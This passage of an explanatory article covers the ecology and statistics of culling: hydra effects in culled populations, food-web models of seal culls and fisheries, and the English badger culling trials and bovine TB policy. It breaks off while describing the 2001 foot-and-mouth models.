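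The effect of a cull depends heavily on which animals are killed. A population of about 120,000 California sea lions was growing by more than 10,000 a year, but DeMaster and Sisson calculated that killing around 2,000 mature females a year would stop the growth. Killing young males would hardly affect it.

A 1976 British plan to cull grey seals included mothers as well as pups. It aimed to reduce the number of seals in Orkney and the Outer Hebrides from 50,000 to 35,000 in five years, but public protest ended it after one year.

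### When removal increases the population

Some culls do increase the population they are meant to reduce. The Ricker model, which fisheries scientists often use for fish that suffer badly from crowding, shows how:

N(t+1) = S·exp[r(1 − S)]

Here N is the number before the cull, S is the number left after it, and a value of 1 stands for carrying capacity. An invented population with r = 1.8 and a carrying capacity of 100 animals stays at 100 without a cull. If a cull kills 30%, the 70 survivors are less crowded and each leaves 1.72 animals on average, counting itself if it lives, so the next count is 120. If the same cull is repeated every year, the count before each cull settles at 115 after a few years.

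A 30% cull leaves 0.7 of the population, so survivors must leave an average of 1/0.7, or 1.43, animals each to restore it. The exponential equals 1.43 when S is 0.80. A population with 0.80 left after losing 30% must have started at 1.15.

| Share killed each year | Steady number before the cull | Steady number after the cull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 105 | 94 |
| 30% | 115 | 80 |
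| 50% | 123 | 61 |
| 70% | 110 | 33 |
| 80% | 53 | 11 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Counts taken before each 30% cull are 15% higher than before the programme began, while counts taken afterwards are 20% lower. A much heavier cull reduces both counts.

Ecologists call a lasting increase of this kind a hydra effect, after the mythical serpent that grew two heads for each one it lost. In the Ricker model, a light cull can cause one only if r is above 1, meaning that a sparse population multiplies at least 2.7-fold in a year. Cormorants multiply far too slowly for this, since their growth in the simple formula never exceeds 27%. Sorenson and Cortez (2020) explain in *How intra-stage and inter-stage competition affect overcompensation in density and hydra effects* that killing one age group can also increase another in species whose adults suppress the young.

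The best field evidence that a culled population can grow past its original size comes from European green crabs, an invasive species, in Seadrift Lagoon in California. Grosholz, Ashton and colleagues (2021), in *Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect, and the failure to eradicate*, describe their own attempt to trap every crab there. Between 2009 and 2013 they cut the population from 125,000 to fewer than 10,000. By August 2014 it had reached about 300,000, most of them juveniles.

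Adult green crabs eat young ones, and the traps caught mainly adults. To test this explanation, the team ran 81 trials, each with one adult and five juveniles in an outdoor tank for 48 hours. An adult about five times as wide as a juvenile had roughly an even chance of eating it, while crabs of similar size rarely ate each other. Size explained only a modest part of the variation between tanks. But the team also tethered young crabs in the field, and far more disappeared in Seadrift when adults were plentiful than in a neighbouring lagoon where adults were scarce.

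The team had monitored four nearby bays where nobody removed crabs, and none had a similar increase, so a good year for crabs along the whole coast is unlikely to explain the explosion in the lagoon. Genetic data also suggested that few crabs reached the lagoon from elsewhere. The comparison with the bays makes the evidence that removal caused the explosion much stronger than in earlier reports, though it still comes from one explosion in one lagoon.

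The catch per trap was slightly lower in 2014 than in 2009, although there were more than twice as many crabs, because the traps were full and juveniles avoided crowded ones. The team knew the true size of the population only because it had marked thousands of crabs and checked how many it caught again. Further trapping then held the population at 30,000 to 50,000 from 2015 to 2018. Removal could therefore keep numbers well below their original level, even though the attempt to eradicate the crabs had briefly more than doubled them.

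In Little Moose Lake, in New York's Adirondack Mountains, seven years of intensive removal increased the total number of smallmouth bass, mainly because there were more immature fish, Zipkin and colleagues (2008) report in *Overcompensatory response of a smallmouth bass (Micropterus dolomieu) population to harvest*. Biologists had removed bass of all ages, so the increase wasn't simply due to sparing the young. There was no comparable lake without removals, so other changes may have contributed.

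Zipkin and colleagues explained the increase with a model of reduced competition, using growth and survival rates from 54 years of data on another lake. Later work on Little Moose Lake added a second explanation. The removals continued twice a year for 20 years, using a boat that stunned the fish with electricity, according to Scientific American's *Evolution Shocks Scientists in an Electric Battle against Invasive Bass*. Bass that grew fast and spawned young were more likely to breed before they were caught, so the population evolved to grow faster and spawn younger. Pete McIntyre, who leads the Cornell University team, said in Adirondack Explorer's *Cornell research contains unexpected lessons for managing invasive fish* that the bass now put much more energy into reproduction than their ancestors did. Growth and maturity rates measured before a long cull may therefore be wrong by the end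 of it, even if the original model was right.

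## Culling predators to protect their prey

Killing most of a predator's population does not guarantee that its prey will increase. The usual argument for culling seals to help a fishery is that if seals eat 100,000 tonnes of a fish each year, killing half of them should leave another 50,000 tonnes for boats to catch. This assumes that nothing else in the food web changes. But a fish that escapes a seal may starve, or another fish may eat it, and that other fish may now be more common because fewer seals are eating it.

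### How a seal cull can reduce a fish stock

Suppose that seals eat a small fish and also a larger, predatory fish that feeds on the small one. F, P and S stand for the numbers of small fish, predatory fish and seals. In this invented food web, the yearly growth rates per head are:

small fish: r − aF − bP − cS

predatory fish: q − dP − gS

Without crowding or predators, the small fish would grow at rate r and the predatory fish at rate q. Crowding lowers the small fish's growth rate by a, and the predatory fish's by d, for each unit of their own numbers. The effect of the predatory fish on the small fish through predation is b. The seals' effect is c on the small fish and g on the predatory fish.

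Both populations settle where their growth rates are zero. The second equation then gives P = (q − gS)/d, and putting that into the first gives:

F = [r − bq/d + (bg/d − c)S]/a

If bg is greater than cd, the coefficient of S is positive. More seals then mean more small fish, so a cull reduces the stock it was meant to increase.

In this example, r = 1.5, q = 1, a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0.3 and d = 0.5, and a cull reduces the seals from 1 to 0.5. Then cd is 0.15, while bg is 0.10 if g is 0.2 and 0.20 if g is 0.4.

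| | g = 0.2 | g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predatory fish before and after the cull | 1.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 1.6 |
| Growth rate the small fish gain from having fewer seals | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Growth rate they lose to extra predatory fish | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Small fish before and after the cull | 0.40, then 0.45 | 0.60, then 0.55 |

The seals' direct effect on the small fish is the same in both columns. The outcome depends on how strongly the seals had been suppressing the predatory fish, which a study of the small fish alone would not measure. The estimates also have to be accurate. With g at 0.2 the cull works, but errors of just over 10% in each of b, c, d and g are enough to reverse the answer if they are all in the unfavourable direction.

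Early results can also make a failed cull look successful. With g at 0.4, the small fish increase at first, because the seals disappear at once and the predatory fish take time to multiply. The small fish are 7% more numerous about a year after the cull, return to their original number after three and a half years, and settle 8% below it.

### Adding up the indirect effects

Ecologists call a lasting change to one species, such as a cull that people keep up every year, a press perturbation. To predict its effects they use a community matrix, a table of the direct effect that each species has on the growth of every other. For the two fish it looks like this:

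| | Effect of small fish | Effect of predatory fish |
|---|---|---|
| On small fish | −a | −b |
| On predatory fish | e | −d |

The new term, e, is the benefit that the predatory fish get from eating the small ones. Inverting the matrix and reversing its signs gives the net effects, which include every indirect route:

| | Boost to small fish | Boost to predatory fish |
|---|---|---|
| Change in small fish | d/(ad + be) | −b/(ad + be) |
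| Change in predatory fish | e/(ad + be) | a/(ad + be) |

Removing one unit of seals raises the growth rate of the small fish by c and that of the predatory fish by g. Multiplying these by the top-row entries and adding the products gives a change in the small fish of (cd − bg)/(ad + be). The cull is harmful under the same condition as before, so e makes the effect smaller without changing its direction.

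The same calculation works for any number of species if the community has a stable balance and the perturbation is small, conditions that *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* sets out. A cull of half the seals may be too large to meet the second condition. Filling in the matrix is a bigger problem, because a matrix for 30 species has up to 900 entries and ecologists have measured few of them.

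In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis found that if ecologists know the strength of each direct interaction only to within a factor of ten, they often cannot predict whether a species will increase or decrease in the long term, or which interactions matter most. In the invented web, for example, suppose b, c, d and g could each lie anywhere in the same tenfold range, with the same probability distribution. Then bg would exceed cd exactly half the time, and the equations would predict the direction of change no better than chance.

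Better measurements do not remove the indirect effects. In *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009) analysed nine food webs with unusually good data, from a Scottish estuary, an English stream and seven soils. For the stream, biologists had dissected the guts of more than 4,000 predators. In 40% of the links between a predator and its prey, the predator's net effect on the prey was positive, so a lasting reduction in the predator would eventually reduce the prey as well. These positive effects occurred mostly where the predator's direct effect on the prey was weak.

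The 40% figure was calculated, not measured by removing predators. Montoya and colleagues also had to estimate many interaction strengths in the estuary from body sizes. None of the nine food webs was an open ocean with seals, so the figure can't be used to estimate the odds that a particular seal cull will backfire. But it does make it hard for managers to dismiss such reversals as rare exceptions.

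Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, used simulations to test how accurately the strengths of interactions between species need to be measured. A web with only about 25 interactions between pairs of species already required very accurate estimates. However, even poor estimates gave better predictions on average than knowing only who eats whom. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (2013) proposes that ecologists with limited money for fieldwork use the model to find the species and rates that most affect the prediction, measure those, and run the model again.

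### Fur seals and hake off South Africa

South Africa's dispute over Cape fur seals involved the same kind of food web as the invented example. In *Interactions of the South African Fur Seal and Fisheries*, Wickens (1989) estimated that there were 1.5 million of these seals in 1988, eating more than 2 million tons of fish a year. Seal numbers had grown while stocks of pilchard and of hake, a relative of cod, had declined, and fishermen blamed the seals.

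In 1984 the environment minister adopted a policy of reducing the seal population. It called for culls at several colonies and, at one colony, for driving females away as they came ashore to give birth. According to Wickens, the policy had no scientific basis, because nobody knew how having fewer seals would affect the fish. In 1986 the Diemont Commission, a government inquiry into fishing quotas, also recommended reducing the seal population. Critics found many errors in what it wrote about seals. The next year an informal conference asked the government to suspend the policy until scientists had examined the reasoning behind it.

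Fishermen also complained that seals took fish from their nets, damaged gear and disturbed fishing, especially for the purse-seine fleet, which surrounds shoals with a net. Wickens concluded that this was a real problem, and that it biased fishermen towards seeing seals as competitors for the stock. A crew that watches seals empty its net has good evidence that it lost catch that day, but this doesn't show how many hake there would be without seals.

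Wickens built a simple model with a single population of hake, and it predicted higher yields if seals ate less hake. She warned that interactions between species could turn the gain into a loss. The fishery catches two species of hake, and the larger shallow-water hake eat small deep-water hake, so seals that eat shallow-water hake may be protecting the deep-water ones.

After a workshop in Cape Town in 1991, the fisheries scientists André Punt and Doug Butterworth built a model that could include this, which they published in 1995. FAO's *Models for an ecosystem approach to fisheries* describes it as the first "minimum realistic model", one that includes only the species likely to have important interactions with the species of interest. Its components were the hake, the seals, other large predatory fish and the fishery, which together accounted for more than 90% of hake deaths. In the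 model, seals and hake ate more hake when hake were plentiful, up to a daily limit. Each version ran 100 times over 20 simulated years, with quotas set by the rule that managers were using at the time. The quota rule matters because a larger stock helps a fishery only if the quota rises with it.

Müller and Butterworth (2011), in *A brief summary of past analyses taking hake cannibalism and inter-species predation*, summarise what the different versions predicted.

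| Version of the model | Effect of a seal cull on the hake fishery |
|---|---|
| One combined hake species | Catch rates and profits rise with the size of the cull |
| One combined species, with hake forming 10% of the seals' diet instead of 15% | Only a particularly large cull brings a noticeable benefit |
| Two species, with seals eating only shallow-water hake | The cull harms the fishery |
| Two species, with seals eating both | The harm is less marked |

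In the third version, the deep-water hake correspond to the small fish in the invented example, and the shallow-water hake to the predatory fish. Seals eat no deep-water hake, so c is zero, bg is always greater than cd, and a cull must reduce the deep-water hake. The shallow-water hake increase, but in the model they gain less than the deep-water hake lose.

The decision therefore depends on how much deep-water hake the seals eat. The stomach data could hardly establish this, partly because seal stomachs are difficult to interpret. FAO reports that Punt and Butterworth varied many assumptions, but only heavier seal predation on deep-water hake notably changed the main result. The two summaries of their work also differ on which result was the main one. Müller and Butterworth, drawing on Punt's longer 1995 account, treat the version with a single combined species as the base case, while FAO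 treats the two-species version as the base case. A minister who read only about the base case could have drawn opposite advice from the two documents.

The 1991 workshop had set a sensible standard for such work. It warned against relying on the model's exact numbers, but considered it noteworthy if a cull consistently raised or lowered the same measure under many different assumptions. The case for a cull failed this standard because the benefits, though consistent when the model had one hake species, disappeared when it had two.

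### Why a small model may be better

A small model needs fewer numbers, so scientists can check more of them against data. The hake model's results depended heavily on one number, the feeding rate of large hake. According to FAO, Punt and a colleague estimated from stomach contents that the largest hake eat only about once every ten days. Without this low rate, the model had become what Butterworth called a "perpetual-fishing-machine". Large hake ate so many small ones that catching more large hake left more small hake alive, which allowed even larger catches. The modellers noticed this mistake because the result was absurd, but they might have missed a similar one in part of a model with dozens of species.

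Data were already sparse for the small model. No one had measured how fast hake digest food, so the team used rates from experiments on related fish. Multispecies assessments in the North Sea, which estimate how many fish of each age are eaten by other fish, relied on tens of thousands of stomachs collected in 1981 and 1991. Few other seas have comparable data.

Even a small model can be hard to fit. Ross-Gillespie and Butterworth (2013), in *Incorporating cannibalism and inter-species predation effects into the hake assessment model*, tried to update the work with newer data, including 7,692 hake stomachs that contained food. They left out seals and other predatory fish to get the model working for the two hake species first. Some versions oscillated, and in others the hake died out. The model fitted the data reasonably only after they reduced predation below the level they thought realistic.

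### Why a large model may be better

A small model can leave out a species that would reverse its prediction, which is the strongest reason for using a large one. Yodzis made this argument in the fur seal dispute. In 1998 he tested how many links a modeller can safely remove from a food web, using a model of the wider web in the Benguela. This is the cold current off south-western Africa where the seals and hake live. Removing a link made little difference if it supplied less than 10% of the predator's food and accounted for less than 10% of all predation on the prey. When he removed stronger links, the predictions became unreliable. FAO attributes this to "diffuse effects", which travel through a web by many separate routes and may add up to a large effect.

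The seals' link to hake passes this test for inclusion, since hake made up 14–15% of their diet. But a model that covers 90% of hake deaths may still omit much of what else the seals eat, and a cull would reduce predation on those species too. Some of them may eat young hake or compete with hake for food. *Culling predators to protect fisheries* (Yodzis 2001) is subtitled "a case of accumulating uncertainties".

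Modelers must still choose what to include in a larger model. *Model uncertainty in the ecosystem approach to fisheries* (Hill, Watters and colleagues, 2007) describes a test in which another team built nine models of the same food web. The models differed in how they grouped the species and which weak links they kept, and they gave very different predictions of how the web would respond to heavy fishing and recover from it. The data are often too sparse to show which version of a complex model is best.

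Sometimes, though, rival models produce the same key result. Hill and colleagues also describe a study that tried six assumptions about how whales and their relatives respond to scarce prey. Many results changed with the assumption, but under all six, heavy fishing of the prey did longer-lasting harm to these animals than killing them directly.

It makes sense to assess a proposed cull with a small model first, then use a larger food web to look for missing species that could reverse the result. Splitting hake into two species improved the advice more than adding dozens of weakly connected species probably would have. If small and large models still give different answers about whether the prey will increase, a precise forecast from either is of little use. The proposal then depends on a guess about the food web, and those proposing the cull should have to give evidence for it.

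### Simulated removals and real ones

Morissette, Christensen and Pauly (2012), in *Marine Mammal Impacts in Exploited Ecosystems*, used seven large models to test what would happen if marine mammals disappeared. The models covered areas including the Benguela, the North Sea, the eastern Bering Sea and the north-west Atlantic, and each divided its food web into 26 to 40 groups of species. To try to drive the marine mammals extinct in the models, the team hunted every group of them at a rate that would kill 63% in a year if there were no other deaths.

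Removing marine mammals brought no clear gain for fisheries. The total weight of living things generally stayed much the same, and some species declined. One reason is that the mammals mostly ate species other than those that fisheries mainly caught. On a scale where plants are at level 1 and plant-eaters at level 2, the mammals' food averaged 2.88 and the fisheries' catch 3.42. Morissette and colleagues warn that competition may grow as fisheries turn to species lower in the food web.

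These results are good evidence against the general claim that fewer marine mammals mean more fish. They are weaker evidence about any one fishery, because a sea's total biomass can stay level while a valuable stock doubles. The forecasts also depend heavily on a parameter called vulnerability, which limits how much extra mortality a predator can cause if its numbers rise. Setting vulnerability low amounts to assuming that extra predators hardly affect their prey. The team used values that earlier modellers had fitted to historical records, but those records are a good test of the value for seals only if seal numbers changed a lot during the period they cover.

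Even in simple models, culling a top predator does not always increase a fishery's catch. *The interplay between fishery yield and top predator culling* compares four theoretical food webs in which a fishery and a top predator compete. Culling the predator could raise the catch, lower it, or do either depending on the circumstances.

Real culls have settled fewer of these arguments than they should have. People have culled marine mammals in many parts of the world, mostly seals and sea lions near the coast but sometimes dolphins and large whales. They have rarely checked how far the predators declined or whether the intended prey increased. Without such checks, a failed cull is hard to tell from a successful one, and supporters can cite either as a precedent.

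A cull with a narrower aim is easier to check. Fur seals catch fledgling Cape gannets, an endangered seabird, in the water as the birds leave their colonies. Selectively killing seals reduced this predation within the same year. Killing a seal gives the fledglings it would have eaten an immediate chance to escape, without another species having to respond first. But seals were also less likely to take fledglings when there were more fish in the sea, so protecting the fish might help both the birds and the seals.

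### Grey seals and cod in the Gulf of St Lawrence

The case for a cull is strongest where the prey is close to disappearing and people have already stopped most of the fishing, as with cod in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence, in eastern Canada. A University of British Columbia researcher wrote in The Conversation that the stock kept declining despite fishery closures from 2009, and that scientists forecast it would become locally extinct if nothing changed. The scientists blamed grey seals, which numbered about 500,000, and suggested that an effective cull would have to remove more than 65% of them, or more than 325,000 animals.

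So many seals would have to be culled because a seal population with plenty of other food does not shrink when cod become scarce. If it also goes on eating the same weight of cod, its effect on the stock is that of a fixed quota that nobody can reduce. For example, if seals eat 8 units a year from the invented stock with r = 0.4 and K = 100, the stock declines below its tipping point of 28 even if boats catch nothing. If each seal keeps eating the same amount of cod, the cull needed to stop the decline grows as the stock shrinks.

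| Cod stock | Surplus production | Share of seals to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4 | 20% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 55% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 76% |

These percentages would only hold the stock steady, and rebuilding it would take a larger cull. Each year that the stock declines while people wait for better evidence increases the number of seals they would have to kill.

The table assumes, pessimistically, that seals don't switch to other fish as cod become harder to find. If they do switch, they would eat fewer cod, and a small stock could survive without a cull. Whether they switch is one of the most useful things to know before deciding, but a diet study from years when cod were common can't show this. Seals may keep eating cod even when few are left, because the remaining cod may gather in places where seals find them easily.

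Earlier evidence against the seals was indirect. FAO describes a 2005 study by Chouinard and colleagues, who examined whether growing numbers of grey seals had raised the natural mortality of cod. They did not include seals in their model but estimated the trend in natural mortality from a stock assessment, which cannot identify what is killing the cod. Unreported catches might explain the mortality of northern cod, but they are a less convincing explanation in the southern Gulf once the fishery has closed, unless boats fishing for other species are killing large numbers of cod.

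Past Canadian advice also gives reason for caution. In 1986, a royal commission on seals and sealing concluded that culling grey seals would be worth the cost. Wickens reports that a later review found this conclusion invalid because of the many cumulative errors in the commission's work. Even good evidence that grey seals harm cod in the southern Gulf would not justify culling harp seals to help northern cod, because the seal species and the cod stock are both different.

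The proposed cull also differs in purpose from the South African one, which was meant to increase the catch from a working hake fishery. The two-species model suggested that cull could reduce the catch instead. In the southern Gulf, the cod may vanish without a cull, so the chance that a cull would reduce them further is a weaker argument against trying one. The main risk is that people kill several hundred thousand seals and the cod disappear anyway. This could happen if seals also eat fish that prey on young cod, or if the cull is too small. Half the required cull would still kill more than 160,000 seals, and in the invented example it would not stop the decline.

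## Culling animals to control disease

Governments also cull wild animals and livestock to stop diseases from spreading. The theory behind these culls is simpler than food web theory and gives managers a definite target, a population density below which the disease dies out by itself.

### The density threshold

Suppose each infected badger infects βN others a year, where N is the number of badgers per square kilometre, and stays infectious for D years. While most other badgers are still healthy, each case leads to

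R = βND

new cases. The disease spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1, so the threshold density is 1/(βD). In an invented population with β = 0.1, D = 2 and 10 badgers per square kilometre, R is 2 and the threshold is 5. A cull that leaves 3 badgers per square kilometre lowers R to 0.6. A hundred infected badgers then infect 60 others, those infect 36, and the disease eventually disappears.

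This assumes that badgers meet more often where they are more crowded. But badgers live in groups that defend territories, and a badger may catch the disease mainly from its own group. If a cull removes half the groups and leaves the rest intact, each infected badger still meets about as many others as before. R then stays near 2, and there is no threshold density below which the disease dies out.

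The formula also assumes that survivors behave as they did before the cull. If the 3 remaining badgers per square kilometre roam further and each meets two thirds more badgers than the formula predicts, R returns to 1. The culling must also continue, because births and newcomers refill the population, and newcomers may bring the infection. Even continued culling will not eliminate the disease if another species keeps reintroducing it, as cattle can by infecting badgers.

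In *Bovine TB strategy review update*, written for the British government, Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues (2025) cite models in which vaccinating 30–40% of badgers could be enough to bring R below 1, though eradication might take 20 to 30 years. If making 40% of badgers immune is enough, R before vaccination can't be above 1.67, since 60% of 1.67 is 1. By the simple formula, a cull that kept numbers 40% lower would also end the disease. The target in England was a reduction of at least 70%, because a large field trial had suggested that lighter culling could increase TB.

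### The badger trial

Bovine tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial disease of cattle that costs taxpayers in England about £100 million a year. Scientists first found the bacterium in a British badger in 1971. The government soon began culling badgers, at one time by gassing their burrows with hydrogen cyanide, as *Wild Animal Tuberculosis* recounts. Two decades later the government still did not know whether culling reduced TB in cattle, and in 1997 a review led by the zoologist John Krebs recommended an experiment to find out.

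The Randomised Badger Culling Trial used 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres each, in parts of England where many cattle had TB. The organisers grouped the areas into ten triplets and randomly assigned each area in a triplet a different treatment. In proactive areas, teams trapped and shot badgers on all accessible land about once a year. In reactive areas, they killed badgers only around farms where cattle had recently caught TB. In the remaining areas, they surveyed badgers but killed none. Culling began in 1998 and ended in 2005, and the trial cost about £49 million, according to *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* (Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues, 2024).

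The main measure was the number of confirmed breakdowns. A breakdown is a TB outbreak in a herd, and it is confirmed if a slaughtered animal has typical lesions or a laboratory grows the bacterium from it. The table totals the published counts for the ten proactive areas and the ten unculled ones.

| Confirmed breakdowns | Proactive areas | Unculled areas |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, in the three years before culling | 259 | 254 |
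| Inside, from the first cull to September 2005 | 404 | 478 |
| Up to 2 km outside, over the same period | 307 | 263 |

If breakdowns inside the proactive areas had risen in the same proportion as in the unculled ones, there would have been about 487, and the actual number was 17% lower. The trial's statistician, Christl Donnelly, and her colleagues published a fuller analysis in 2006 that allowed for differences between triplets and in the number of herds. They estimated a reduction of 19%, with a 95% range of 6% to 29%.

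Just outside the proactive areas, breakdowns rose by an estimated 29%, with a range of 6% to 57%, which cancelled out most of the benefit. There were 711 breakdowns in and around the culled areas and 741 in and around the unculled areas, a difference of only 4%.

The government stopped reactive culling early, in 2003, after an interim analysis found more confirmed breakdowns in the reactive areas than in the unculled ones. Breakdowns in the reactive areas also tended to last longer. According to *The Effect of Badger Culling on Breakdown Prolongation and Recurrence*, the odds of a prolonged breakdown during the culling were 1.7 times those in unculled areas, with a range of 1.1 to 2.4.

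### Why killing badgers might spread TB

The trial's scientists attributed the increases to perturbation, in which a cull breaks up territorial groups and the survivors roam more widely, meeting more badgers and cattle. On this account, a reactive cull would be the worst kind, because it disturbs many badgers while killing few. A proactive cull would help in the middle of the area, where few badgers survive, but do harm around the edge, where survivors and neighbouring badgers move into vacant territory.

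Field studies support several steps of this explanation. *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses* (Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly, 2024) cites research that found badgers ranged more widely, mixed more and were more often infected after culling. The benefit to cattle in the proactive areas also grew with distance from the boundary and with each yearly cull.

If perturbation is real, larger culls should control disease better, because the ring of land around them is smaller relative to the culled area. A 2-kilometre ring around a circular cull of 100 square kilometres covers 83 square kilometres, or 83% of the culled area. Around a cull of 300 square kilometres, the ring covers 135 square kilometres, or 45%.

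The evidence for harm outside the culls is less certain than the original estimate suggests. In one alternative analysis, which assumes that breakdowns rise in proportion to the number of herds and their time at risk, the estimated increase is only 10%, with a range from a 9% fall to a 33% rise. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, conclude from such results that proactive culling had no effect on cattle in neighbouring areas. Mills and colleagues, however, found a high probability of harm across a range of models. The field studies measured badger movements separately, so even if the increase in cattle TB was partly due to chance, that would not show that badgers stayed where they were.

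### Counts or rates?

The trial was meant to settle a long controversy, but *‘Big science’ in the field* (Cassidy, 2015) describes how people on both sides contested and reinterpreted its findings. The recent dispute is about how to allow for the number of herds. In one triplet, the proactive area had 72 confirmed breakdowns among 245 herds, and the unculled area had 40 among 131. The yearly rates per herd were almost the same, at 6.1% and 6.3%.

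The 2006 analysis estimated from its data that doubling the number of herds would raise breakdowns by only about 4%. Torgerson and colleagues consider this implausible. When they instead assumed that breakdowns are proportional to the number of herds, the estimated reduction in breakdowns from culling fell to 14%, with a range from a 31% reduction to a 9% increase. They also argued that the original model was too complex for its data, because it estimated 13 parameters from only 20 areas. Such a model can fit chance differences between areas and then predict new cases badly. Simpler models without any effect of culling scored better on a standard measure of predictive power.

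Mills and colleagues replied that proportionality is itself a strong assumption. They added that their aim was to estimate the effect of culling, and that predictive power is not the only test of a model used for that purpose. They tried other models and time periods, and reported probabilities of 91% to 99.5% that culling had reduced confirmed breakdowns during the trial. Torgerson and colleagues then reported errors in five of the eight models used to calculate those probabilities. In some of the five, a coding mistake had left out the adjustment for herd numbers.

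Godfray and colleagues tried a third method. Donnelly had sat on their panel for a 2018 review, but she stood down before this one and another statistician, Bernard Silverman, replaced her. The panel agreed with Torgerson and colleagues that rates were the natural measure, but modelled the odds that a herd would have a breakdown. It estimated a 17% reduction, with a range of 3% to 30%. This method has its own weakness, since it treats each herd as having at most one breakdown, although one triplet was in the trial for nearly seven years.

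The three estimates, 14%, 17% and 19%, are close together. The analysts disagree mainly about how certain it is that the true effect is not zero. A figure in the middle is a reasonable best guess, but a minister who thinks killing a protected animal requires strong proof has less reason to cull than the 2006 paper suggested.

Another, more serious objection to culling is that its benefit disappears when analysts include unconfirmed breakdowns, in which cattle fail the skin test but show no further sign of TB after slaughter. Torgerson and colleagues argue that these herds were infected too, because the test almost never gives a false positive and post-mortem inspection misses many infections.

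But even rare false positives add up in a large herd. If the test wrongly flagged one healthy animal in 5,000, about 4% of healthy herds of 200 would fail each round of testing. Culling badgers could not prevent those failures, so counting them would make a real benefit of culling harder to detect. Godfray and colleagues want more research on which measure to use.

### From the trial to the licensed culls

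The scientists who oversaw the trial concluded in 2007 that culling badgers could not meaningfully contribute to controlling cattle TB in Britain. David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, thought the same results showed that removing badgers from large areas could help. They disagreed partly about what was practical, because the trial had shown a modest gain at great expense and King gave less weight to the cost.

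The government at the time decided against culling, but the one elected in 2010 favoured it. From 2013 Natural England, the agency that licenses the killing of protected species, issued culling licences to groups of farmers. Each cull initially had to cover at least 150 square kilometres and reduce the badger population by at least 70%.

Meeting that target required a count of the badgers, and the first two culls showed that the counts were unreliable. During the 2013 culls, the government lowered its estimate from about 2,400 badgers to about 1,450 in Somerset, and from about 3,400 to 2,350 in Gloucestershire. Contractors in Somerset killed roughly 850 badgers in the first six weeks, which was 35% of the first estimate but 59% of the second. The revision would have lowered a 70% target there from 1,680 badgers to 1,015. If perturbation is real, such an error is dangerous because a cull that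 kills too few badgers can appear to have nearly reached its target.

The culls nevertheless spread across most of the areas where cattle TB was common. By July 2025, Natural England had granted 73 licences covering almost 33,000 square kilometres, and contractors had killed 247,278 badgers.

### Did the licensed culls work?

Farmers applied for these culls where TB was worst, so the culled areas were not chosen at random. The government tightened controls on cattle at the same time. From 2017, herds with confirmed breakdowns in the culled areas also had to have a more sensitive blood test, the interferon gamma test. Between 2017 and 2021 it identified about 19,600 cattle for slaughter, slightly more than the routine skin test did.

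Godfray and colleagues compare three studies of the results of culling. One, from 2019, matched culled areas with similar unculled ones. After four years, breakdowns were 51–62% lower in the culled areas in Gloucestershire and 26–36% lower in those in Somerset. Breakdowns did not increase around the edges of the culled areas in either county. Results after two years in Dorset were inconclusive.

A 2022 study led by the ecologist Tom Langton, who also worked on the reanalyses with Torgerson, compared all the culled land in the high-risk part of England with all the unculled land there, year by year, and found no significant effect. The method could easily have missed an effect because it pooled newly culled areas with those culled for longer. For example, suppose two areas start with 20 breakdowns per 100 herds and the unculled land has 15. Culling halves the rate in the first area to 10,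 and then culling starts in the second area, where the rate is still 20. The culled average is now 15, the same as on the unculled land, so the comparison shows no benefit.

The third study, by Colin Birch and colleagues in 2024, avoided this problem by measuring how each of 52 areas changed after its own culling began. Confirmed breakdowns fell by 56% (range 41% to 69%), and total breakdowns fell by more than 40%. These figures include the effects of everything else that changed when culling started, including the additional blood tests in many areas. The 56% fall is also about three times the reduction inside the trial's proactive areas. The licensed culls were larger and often longer, which may explain some of the difference, but it would be rash to attribute the whole fall to badger culling.

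Genetic evidence confirms that badgers infect cattle, but more in some places than in others. Researchers can estimate which way the infection travelled by comparing the DNA of bacteria from both species. At Woodchester Park in Gloucestershire, badgers infected cattle about ten times as often as cattle infected badgers. In samples from the badger trial the ratio was about two to one, and at a site in Northern Ireland cattle infected badgers more often than the reverse. In the two English studies, most transmission was within each species. A threshold calculated for badgers alone is therefore a poor guide wherever cattle keep reinfecting them.

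Godfray and colleagues conclude that the package of measures reduced TB and that culling probably contributed, although nobody can statistically separate its effect from those of the other measures. This conclusion is sensible because some of the decline came before the blood test became compulsory, so the test can't explain all of it.

By then the government had decided to stop culling badgers. Defra's *Badger Culling Policy in England* (2026) reports that the last 20 licences in the worst-affected regions expired in January 2026, and that culling under the one remaining licence, in Cumbria, has also ended. On 5 November 2026 the government adopted a strategy to eradicate bovine TB from England by 2038. The strategy relies on better testing and vaccination, and the government hopes to introduce a cattle vaccine by 2030.

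FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered in a year* (2026) reports that new breakdowns fell by 22% in a year, but the number of cattle slaughtered in the high-risk area rose by 4%. Neither figure is much evidence of the effect of ending culling, because contractors were still killing badgers in the autumn of 2025. Later figures will be hard to interpret too, since vaccination and testing are expanding as the culls stop. After the badger trial, cattle TB returned to nearly its earlier level within about five years, much faster than the badger model in *A simulation model to predict the most efficient way* predicts. Either the model predicts too slow a return or something other than badgers brought the disease back.

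### Foot-and-mouth in 2001

In 2001 the badger trial had to pause because of an outbreak of foot-and-mouth, a much faster-spreading viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. The government banned livestock movements within three days of the first confirmed British case in February, and slaughtered the animals on infected farms. The disease kept spreading, and King brought together several teams of modellers to advise on what else to do.

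Their models treated the farm, rather than the animal, as the unit that catches and passes on the disease. R is then the number of farms that each infected farm infects. Culling a healthy neighbour lowers R by removing a farm that the virus could reach next. The three main groups represented this local spread differently:

- Imperial College London's team, led by Roy Anderson and Neil Ferguson, used equations for the numbers of neighbouring pairs of farms in which one, both or neither had the disease. Their model had no map of individual farms.
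- A team from Cambridge and Edinburgh, including Matt Keeling and Mark Woolhouse, simulated every farm at its location. The risk depended on the animals on each farm and fell with distance from an infected one.
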